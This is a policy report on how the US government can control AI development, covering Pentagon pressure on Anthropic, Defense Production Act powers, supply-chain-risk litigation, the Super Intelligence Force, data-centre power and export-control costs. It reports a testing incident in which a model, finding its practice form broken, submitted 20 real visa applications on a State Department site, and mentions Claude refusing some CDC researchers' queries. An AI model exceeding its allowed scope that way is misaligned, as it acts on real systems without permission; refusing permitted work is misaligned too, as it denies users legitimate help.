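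Leading models might also come to need hundreds of chips for each copy, or days of computation for each difficult task, which could make limits on chips matter again. Attackers would then need a data centre, which officials can find, instead of a few dozen rented processors. The sizes of Kimi K3 and the planned GLM-5.5 point in that direction, but the $1.19 attack attempt and the much smaller GLM-5.4 point the other way. An independent test of Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.4 matches models of two to three trillion parameters would help show which trend is stronger.

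Control over computing power could also disappear. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If it can, Chinese developers will be able to train and publish new flagship models without renting American chips abroad, and the November rule will no longer delay them.

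## Direct pressure on the AI companies

The US government can put direct pressure on the leading American AI developers because they have offices, staff and bank accounts in the United States, whereas a published Chinese model is beyond its reach. It can ask these companies for promises, set conditions when it buys from them, exclude them from federal supply, order them to do work, or try to take them over. The table lists these measures from mild to severe.

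| Measure | What makes it binding | Use on AI developers by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Nothing directly | Six companies signed a White House accord |
| Contract terms | The company's signature | The Pentagon asks its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use |
| Exclusion from supply | Procurement law | The Pentagon bars Anthropic from its contracts |
| Priority orders | Defense Production Act | Routine in defence buying, including software |
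| Compelled contracts and allocation | The same Act, though courts have barely tested these powers | Threatened against Anthropic |
| Seizure or ownership | New legislation and compensation | No known attempt |

### What the Pentagon demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history, most of which neither side disputes.

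Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the two bans, which existed only in the contract.

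In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" before Claude could go on GenAI.mil, a new military AI platform. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

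The case for the Pentagon is that a military can't plan an operation around a supplier that may object to it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a vital supplier may not keep control over lawful military uses. The two sides disagreed about who should decide which uses to allow when the law has fallen behind the technology. A clause allowing every lawful use leaves that decision to Congress and the Pentagon, and Anthropic objected that the law allowed too much.

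Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. Or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

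### Whether the Defense Production Act could change a model

Officials routinely use Title I of the DPA to give a contract one of two priority ratings, DO or DX. The supplier must fill a rated order before any unrated one, and DX orders go ahead of DO orders. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, describes this as queue-jumping, since the government gets the same product as everyone else, but sooner. Priority would not have helped Hegseth, who already had Claude and objected to its terms.

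Title I also lets the President compel a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government used allocation in the Korean War to ration copper and aluminium. Its later use is unclear. Rozenshtein cites COVID-19 orders that redirected medical supplies, while the Institute for Law & AI found no use of the allocation power since the Cold War. Either way, courts have had little chance to define its limits.

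Hegseth wanted the existing model on different terms. The government could argue that Claude without the restrictions is still the same product, and that the power to set conditions covers the terms of sale. Anthropic could answer that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the order would demand something new. Commerce Department regulations partly support Anthropic. By default, a company may refuse a rated order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms, but the department can override both rules. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

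An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests would be much harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make. The government could reply that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, but the government was relying on a much weaker statute in that case. Forced retraining might also breach the First Amendment if courts treat training a model as expression, a question they have not settled.

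An order to retrain a model would also be harder to enforce than an order for ventilators. Nobody can specify exactly how a model should behave after retraining, so it would be hard to show that a company had failed to comply.

A company that received such an order would probably obey under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and ask a court to suspend it within days. Hegseth never issued one. The threat may have been more useful than an order, since a company has to plan for the possibility of losing in court.

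The government could also use the Act indirectly. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that officials could in theory allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that met safety requirements, or order other developers to put different work ahead of dangerous models. Officials would not have to dictate a model's behaviour, but the Institute calls this approach unprecedentedly aggressive.

The Trump administration has used the Defense Production Act mainly to spend money. In October, the President invoked it to offer financial incentives for oil, The Straits Times reported. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticises presidents of both parties for turning the Act into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Title I is due for renewal in December, and the House committee's plan to limit it to declared emergencies and disasters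 would make it harder to use in a dispute over contract terms.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Anthropic was still to serve the Pentagon itself for up to six months.

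In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement statutes. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results:

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
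| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of a hearing beforehand | Breach of due process | Harmless error |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation remains in force |

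Judge Rita Lin of the San Francisco court found the evidence slim. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael that came after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and told it "we are very close here". Lin concluded that they had wanted to make an example of a critic. But she did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude and wrote that it was free to choose its AI suppliers.

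The Washington court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), two pieces of evidence persuaded the majority. Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had taken the position that its terms did not allow a possible military operation. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, which nobody attributed to Anthropic under this statute.

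That evidence was weaker than it sounds. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. The San Francisco court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority relied instead on the facts that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

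Training affects what a model will refuse, so the concern is real, but it applies to every developer. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that the ruling may turn a power associated with hostile suppliers into one that officials can use against an American company whose terms conflict with their needs.

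Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, claiming that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but a rehearing is plausible because the question now affects every AI company that sells to the Pentagon.

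Until the full court acts, the Pentagon can order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their work for it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises contractors that they have no duty to remove them until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks" and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities.

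### What the dispute shows about contracts

The Pentagon removed Anthropic as a supplier but did not get the terms it wanted. Contract conditions work when a company wants the business more than it objects to the condition. According to Rozenshtein, other leading developers had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by February, and xAI had agreed for classified work too. Anthropic could afford to refuse. It claims that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but on 19 November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, which closed that day at $97.17. They fell back towards the offer price the next morning, around the time of Michael's interview.

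Excluding a supplier also has drawbacks for the buyer. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. By August the government was discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with Anthropic, which it had called a saboteur.

Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic would have put far more pressure on the company. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells cloud services to the Pentagon, so the ban, read literally, would have forced Amazon to choose between them. Lin called the ban a secondary boycott and found that Hegseth had no legal authority for it. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI predicted that courts would probably uphold a presidential order against dealing with companies that refuse safety conditions. That prediction concerned a different statute, but it looks less certain after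 Lin's ruling, especially where the target has publicly criticised the government.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration has asked the whole industry for promises. At a White House meeting on 29 September, six companies signed the Accord, a set of safety commitments for developers of frontier models. President Trump called it "morally binding". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* describes the commitments as voluntary, so a company that broke them would face no penalty under the Accord itself but would risk its standing with the government.

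On 4 October the President created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Michael; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks of AI and the government's role in overseeing it.

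The Force's charter suggests a light touch. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the Force will treat industry as the main manager of risk and look for ways to improve the federal response under existing powers. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* adds that the President has rejected calls for new regulation.

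In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted real visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

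On 17 October Clayton argued that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. He said the Force was considering mandatory reporting. But a task force's announcement cannot create a legal duty, and the incident-handling practices that federal agencies published in October are voluntary.

The government may already have a suitable power in Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets it demand information from industry. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Act to require developers to report on their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. Republicans called this overreach, and President Trump revoked the order. The Institute for Law & AI considered the main legal objections weak, but noted that earlier surveys under the Act were one-time and that a permanent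 reporting duty was unusual. Using the power again would be politically awkward, but it would not need a vote in Congress while the Act is in force.

The Force has asked Michael to design the reporting process. He also wrote the memorandum behind Anthropic's designation, so Anthropic would be reporting its failures to the official who argued that it could not be trusted. Companies report more fully when they do not expect the recipient to use the report against them, so an agency that has no dispute with any of the developers would be more likely to hear about incidents early if it ran the process.

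The FTC could make some of the voluntary promises enforceable. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can demand documents and take action against unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised its safety commitments to customers and then ignored them could face a deception case, even though the Accord has no penalties. However, the inquiry may end without any charge.

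### Whether taking over a laboratory would give control

The government has no ready power to seize an AI company, now that the DPA's requisition power has lapsed. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A seizure would therefore probably need a new law, and the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay for what it took. Model weights would probably count as property too, since the Court held in 1984 that the amendment can protect trade secrets.

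A CNBC interviewer put Anthropic's value at almost $2 trillion when it listed. At that value, a 10 per cent stake would cost the government nearly $200 billion, more than 20 times what it paid for its stake in Intel.

The government would also need the staff. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former technical employee of a leading laboratory, writing as jhallard, argues that nobody has a written recipe for a frontier model. People learn much of the necessary knowledge by practice and cannot easily write it down. Teams depend on it to judge which experiments to trust and to work out why a training run went wrong. Many of the best researchers are already rich, and California law lets them move to a competitor at will.

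The essay imagines the government compelling a laboratory to retrain its model. The staff take twice as long as usual, three or four senior people leave within a month, managers spend their time reorganising, and investors become wary. The government then rescues the company in return for board seats, but government secrecy rules slow the work further, and the laboratory falls behind. This is a thought experiment, not evidence, and investors did not behave as it predicts when they bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026, despite nine months of open conflict with the Pentagon. But nobody forced Anthropic to retrain anything, so its staff never faced the choice on which the scenario depends.

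A seized laboratory that lost its staff would still have its finished model. jhallard estimates that this model would fall behind the best closed ones within a quarter. The British AI Security Institute's measurements, which give a rough check, put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If that lag held, anyone could download a model about as good as the seized one within a year of the seizure.

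Foreign-born researchers make a takeover even harder. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, found that among researchers at American institutions whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. This suggests that people from abroad do most of the top AI research in America, although the sample includes universities and uses place of study as a proxy for origin, so it does not show the make-up of any one company.

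A government laboratory working on secret military projects would have trouble employing many AI researchers, because security clearances generally go only to American citizens. Deemed-export rules could also require licences for some foreign researchers to see model weights. The June export order on Anthropic's models briefly covered some of the company's own engineers for the same reason. Officials have some influence over researchers on temporary visas, who need permission to stay, but using it harshly would encourage them to leave. Some would take their knowledge to competitors abroad, including in China, which the US is trying to slow down.

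### Control without ownership

The government can get much of what it might want from owning an AI company without buying or seizing one. The export order took two models off the market in an evening. Officials can also slow a release by asking for early access, or shut a company out of defence work. These measures all leave the company's staff and investors in place.

The government has also directed dangerous research through contracts before. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory for the government during the development of the atomic bomb, and private contractors still run most American nuclear weapons sites. The government owns the sites and decides what work is done, while the contractors hire the scientists. It could do the same for AI by building its own data centres and paying a willing developer to train models there. Officials would then have a real say over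 those models without forcing anyone to work for them. But the government is the only lawful American customer for nuclear weapons, whereas AI developers have millions of customers, so researchers who disliked government work would have plenty of other jobs.

Contracts of this kind would still give little control over what private laboratories research next or over incidents during their testing. Ownership would make it easier to stop dangerous experiments, because an owner can give orders before anything goes wrong, without waiting for a report. Outside auditors could do much the same at far lower cost, but only if a law or binding contract gave them the power to halt training runs.

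The argument against seizure would weaken if AI systems did most of the research. A government that held the weights and the data centres would then depend less on researchers who might leave, and the seized systems might improve instead of going out of date. The data centres would matter as much as the weights, but developers rent many of theirs from cloud companies, so seizing a laboratory alone might not be enough.

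## Electricity, land and permits for data centres

An AI developer that has chips, researchers and money still needs a building with enough electricity to run the chips. Counties, states and utility companies control most of what the building needs before it can open. President Trump has tried to speed up construction since 2025, but in August 2026 the governor of Texas issued a letter that stopped large data centres from joining the state's main grid.

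### Who decides what a data centre gets

The largest data centres need hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and one large nuclear reactor produces roughly 1,000. A developer first needs land whose zoning allows the project, then asks the local utility for a connection. Engineers study whether existing lines and power plants can meet the extra demand. If they can't, the utility has to build more before the site can run at full power. Large transformers, which lower the voltage of incoming electricity to a level the site can use, often take two years or more to arrive.

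| What the site needs | Who mainly decides | What Washington controls |
|---|---|---|
| Land | County or city, through zoning | Federal land, and some wetland and wildlife permits |
| Grid connection | The utility, under state rules | Rates and terms for interstate transmission |
| New power plants | States and power companies | Nuclear and hydropower licences, interstate gas pipelines |
| Transformers | Private manufacturers | Tariffs, subsidies and priority orders |
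| Air and water permits | Usually state agencies | National standards that the states apply |

Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) explains that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the rates and terms for interstate transmission, while states decide siting, retail service and how retail customers share the costs. Most data centres buy electricity as retail customers, whatever their size. The federal government has even less authority in most of Texas, because the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid that lies almost entirely within the state.

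### Permits, federal land and emergency orders

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told agencies to exempt some AI projects from full environmental review, fast-track others and open federal land to developers, according to *The Weakest Link*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The plan set no target in megawatts or months, so its effect is hard to measure. The effect is probably small for data centres on private land, which may need few federal permits.

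Data centres on federal land do not need county zoning approval. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Developers there still need electricity, either from the local grid or from new plants on site. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommended choosing federal sites mainly by how quickly they could get power. It estimated that the American power system had essentially no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centres would need a new gigawatt of dependable generation. OpenAI, which benefits from faster construction, helped fund the research, but grid operators report a similar shortage.

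The federal government's emergency power over power plants works faster. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order a plant to keep running, usually for 90 days, and can renew the order. In May 2025 Secretary Chris Wright used it to keep open the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan and two units of the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania, days before their owners planned to close them. Together they can produce about 2,200 megawatts. This is the clearest result in megawatts from any of the federal measures, but the orders only kept existing capacity and added none. Campbell's owner reported a net cost of $80 million from the orders by the end of September 2025.

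### Federal rules on connecting large users

In October 2025 Wright asked FERC to write a national rule for connecting users of 20 megawatts or more. FERC had historically declined to regulate how electricity users connect to the grid, and many in the industry doubted that it had the authority. On 18 June 2026 FERC took a narrower step, ordering the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to defend or revise their rules within 60 days. The orders covered five subjects, including faster studies, protection for other customers from the cost of upgrades, and new services for users willing to cut their demand. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders changed no operator's rates or terms and did not apply outside the six regions.

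PJM, which runs the grid from Chicago to the East Coast, made the most ambitious reply. It expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of those, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. On 16 November it proposed studying new power plants and large users together in a single 12-month process, which it says should take half as long as the current one.

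The saving is a forecast. PJM expects to accept the first requests in late November 2027, so the first studies would finish around late 2028, three years after Wright's letter. Developers would then still have to wait for any new lines and transformers.

PJM's proposal for flexible users might save more time. It would let a data centre connect sooner if it could cut its demand within five minutes of an instruction. A first failure to do so would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second would end it. A data centre that has batteries or generators, or can pause a training run, could accept these terms, but one that serves customers around the clock would find them harder to meet.

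Other grid operators have focused on who pays for upgrades. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, proposes to limit what its other customers contribute to the upgrades for each new connection to $500,000 a megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. The $25 million limit would apply to any site above 50 megawatts, so the developer of a one-gigawatt data centre would pay all upgrade costs beyond that amount. Rules like this could slow projects whose developers are short of cash, but they may also reduce local opposition.

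FERC has limited how far federal rules can go. PJM had wanted large new users to arrange their own power supply or be the first to lose electricity in an emergency. In October FERC rejected most of that plan because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*), but it let PJM keep a register of large users. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that PJM expects a power shortage from 2027, and that FERC commissioner David Rosner wants data centres without critical functions cut off before ordinary customers. He said state regulators would have to write that rule.

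The economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive doubt that FERC's regional approach will work. They argue, according to the summary in Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait*, that the grid operators are neither independent nor disinterested, and that public utility regulation was never meant for projects this large and risky. They also find that developers are already avoiding the queue by building their own power plants or reviving old ones, such as the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. A company that can pay for private power can therefore get a data centre running sooner than if it waited for federal reform.

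### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the grid operator ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission of Texas to audit every data centre in ERCOT's connection process, and to let none proceed until they had finished. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) lists what each project must disclose, including its owners, tax breaks, water use and power sources. State regulators had already asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 had replied, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

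Press reports often treated two separate pauses as one. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* sets them apart:

| | Grid pause | Permit pause |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 3 August | 21 September |
| Agency | ERCOT | Texas Commission on Environmental Quality |
| What stopped | The first group study of large users, and approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more | State environmental permits for data centres |
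| Position in late November | No public sign that it had ended | Ended by 16 November |

The grid pause did not cover sites outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso, or projects that generate their own power and need no grid connection. Abbott set no deadline for the audit. ERCOT had finished only collecting information on how the projects affected communities when Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reported in November that it had completed the audit. ERCOT's reports are due by 10 December, and the utility commissioners plan to discuss them on 17 December.

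Headlines greatly overstate the number of delayed projects. In August ERCOT's queue held more than 1,800 requests totalling 474 gigawatts, over five times the record peak demand on its grid. Developers often apply in several places for a single data centre. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, with 302 gigawatts of demand, from its first study. It conditionally placed 204 projects, with 66 gigawatts, in the top group.

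Even 66 gigawatts is about seven times the combined average demand of 403 of the largest American data centres. The Vanguard USA cites a Harvard-led estimate that they used about 82 terawatt-hours in a year, or 9.4 gigawatts on average. The comparison is loose because developers request peak rather than average demand, and may never build everything they ask for.

The permit pause gave the state the information it wanted. By early November, 93 per cent of 465 projects had answered ERCOT's questions, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story reprinted by La Nación. Some construction permits still went through at first, until the environmental agency shut down its automated filing system.

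Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott on 3 November and takes office as governor in January 2027, may go further. She promised to stop data-centre approvals until the legislature passes stricter laws. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, settles the question FERC left to the states. According to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, the law requires that when the grid has to shed demand, transmission companies cut off non-critical large users connected after 2025.

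### New York and other limits

On 14 July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. Her executive order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more, and exempts hospitals, research centres and educational institutions, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). Excluding cooling, 50 megawatts can power about 38,000 H100s, so the order delays large AI sites but not most ordinary data centres.

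The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium in June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026) describes permanent rules in the bill, including a separate electricity rate for data centres and a requirement that they use 90 per cent renewable energy by 2040. Hochul did not sign the bill in July and has until the end of the year to sign it, veto it or ask for amendments. One of its supporters said such bills usually wait until December.

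New York's moratorium on new data centres matters more as a precedent than for the computing power it delays. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) cites a count of 148 data centres in the state and only six more in planning in February. One proposed site in Genesee County would need 500 megawatts, but the state's queue is far smaller than Texas's. Fifteen states were considering bans in July, although Maine's governor had vetoed one. A Gallup poll in March found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities.

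Local decisions can have larger effects. Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the largest concentrations of data centres in the world. In September its board voted to pause new data-centre applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

### American and Chinese construction

The United States still uses more electricity for data centres than China does. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the 2024 figures at 184 to 231 terawatt-hours for the United States and 140 for China. But China is adding generating capacity much faster. Its National Energy Administration reported growth of about 540 gigawatts in 2025, while the US Energy Information Administration counted about 53 gigawatts of new capacity on the US grid.

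The ratio of ten to one overstates the difference. About four-fifths of the Chinese additions are wind and solar plants, which run at full output only part of the time, and the Chinese total includes small rooftop systems that the American total excludes. But the remaining fifth, about 100 gigawatts, is nearly twice everything the United States added. Americans for Responsible Innovation attributes China's speed to central planning, which lets officials build before they have a profitable customer. American utilities usually wait for a customer to commit, partly because regulators may not let them charge households for unused plants.

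Chips lose value while they wait for power. If the speed of the best chips doubles every 1.43 years, a leading chip that waits a year starts work at about 62 per cent of the speed of the newest model, and one that waits two years starts at about 38 per cent. A wait of a year or two for transformers could therefore erase an American lead of the same length in chips.

Nvidia's production indicates how much new power the US needs to keep its lead in AI computing. Epoch AI estimated the company's 2026 production at the equivalent of 23 million H100s. If all of that came as B300s, which draw up to 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips would need about 9.4 gigawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. That is as much as the 403 data centres in the Harvard-led study together use on average. Some of the chips will go abroad, but most of the world's AI computing capacity has so far been in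 the United States.

Nvidia's chips do more computing per megawatt than Huawei's, and China cannot use its surplus electricity for more computing without more chips. China can build power plants more easily than advanced chip factories, so delays to data centres in the United States would reduce the American lead, but China's main obstacle would still be its shortage of chips.

### How far Washington can speed or slow construction

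Over the next year, federal policy can add very little power. It can keep old plants open and help the few projects that are waiting only for a federal permit. By 2028 or 2029 it could matter more, if PJM's faster studies work and FERC approves similar changes elsewhere. New nuclear plants and long transmission lines, where federal licences and money count most, will mostly arrive in the 2030s. The federal government therefore has partial control at best over the speed of construction, and almost no control within the two or three years that many in the industry consider decisive.

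Washington could also slow construction by refusing permits for gas pipelines or raising tariffs on transformers, but that would be a poor way to restrain AI. The effect would take years to appear, existing data centres would keep running, and hospitals and factories need the same equipment. State pauses take effect within a day but apply only in that state. A developer that Texas delays can build its own power plant, move to another state or rent computing power abroad.

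Congress could shift more authority to Washington by giving FERC clear power over how large users connect to the grid. FERC has also kept Wright's proposal open in case the regional approach fails. States that want to protect households from higher bills would resist a national rule, and the rule could not shorten the wait for transformers.

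## What controls cost US suppliers and what foreign rivals gain

Export controls cost American suppliers sales, and opponents argue that those lost sales fund the growth of foreign competitors. The cost is hard to see in Nvidia's accounts. Its quarterly revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, to $115.8 billion, although its licensed AI chips for China brought in only about 2 per cent of that.

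### How a lost sale can help a rival

A chip costs billions of dollars to design, but each copy costs far less to make. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2023), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, bases its case against tighter controls on this fact. Suppose a company spends $5 billion designing a chip and sells a million units, so it has to recover $5,000 of that from each one. If a ban removes a fifth of those sales, the company has to recover $6,250 from each remaining unit, or it will have less to spend on the next design.

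Every customer that turns from Nvidia to Huawei helps Huawei pay for its next chip and improve it. ITIF gives the example of the 7-nanometre phone processor that Huawei made for itself under the controls, and cites an estimate that it would cost the American chip designer Qualcomm $11.8 billion of sales in 2024. Qualcomm's revenue grew by about 9 per cent in its 2024 financial year, to $39 billion. Revenue might have grown faster without Huawei's chip, but a loss of nearly a third of sales should have been visible in that figure.

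A control's harm to the seller matters more than the benefit of denying chips to the buyer if the seller has chips to spare, funds research from current sales, and faces a rival that can quickly make a usable substitute. The harm matters less if other buyers are waiting for the same chips, a parts shortage limits the rival's output, or the customer's government would have closed the market anyway.

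### What economists have measured

The most careful estimate comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper. They studied American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had added to the Entity List or two similar lists. They compared each supplier with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after.

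| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change relative to similar exporters |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 8.6 per cent lower |
| Staff | 6.6 per cent lower |
| Operating profit | Lower by a quarter of its average |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Relations ended with unlisted Chinese customers | 50 to 75 per cent more |
| New Chinese customers | 60 to 68 per cent fewer |

The last two rows show that suppliers pulled back from China much further than the law required. The researchers suggest that suppliers feared future listings, or feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods on to a listed one. Affected suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or in allied countries within three years. Banks also lent them less and charged them more.

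The paper is best known for its estimate that the controls cut the market value of American suppliers by $130 billion. The researchers looked at 250 listings between 2010 and 2022 that affected 156 suppliers. Over the 20 days after an announcement, a supplier's shares fell on average 2.5 per cent further than the market's movements would predict, an average loss of $857 million. They multiplied that by 156 to get the total, which measures the losses investors expected rather than the fall in revenue recorded in company accounts.

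Neither figure is much of a guide to Nvidia, because the study covers listings of particular customers, such as Huawei in 2019, and not the general chip rule of October 2022. Most of the suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery, and few would have had an AI boom to offset their losses. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a later paper by the same researchers (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli), found that mutual funds holding the affected shares had lower and more volatile returns, and that their managers responded by selling shares in companies that export to China.

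The New York study measured capital spending rather than research, which is what ITIF's argument is about. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* fills part of that gap. Its author, Andreas Schumacher, took the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares and used their calls with investors to sort them into those that the controls had affected and those that they had not. He then compared research spending in the two years before and after each control:

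| Control | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, May 2019 | Up about 30 per cent | Up about 30 per cent |
| Chip and machine controls, October 2022 | Up 68 per cent | Up 27 per cent |

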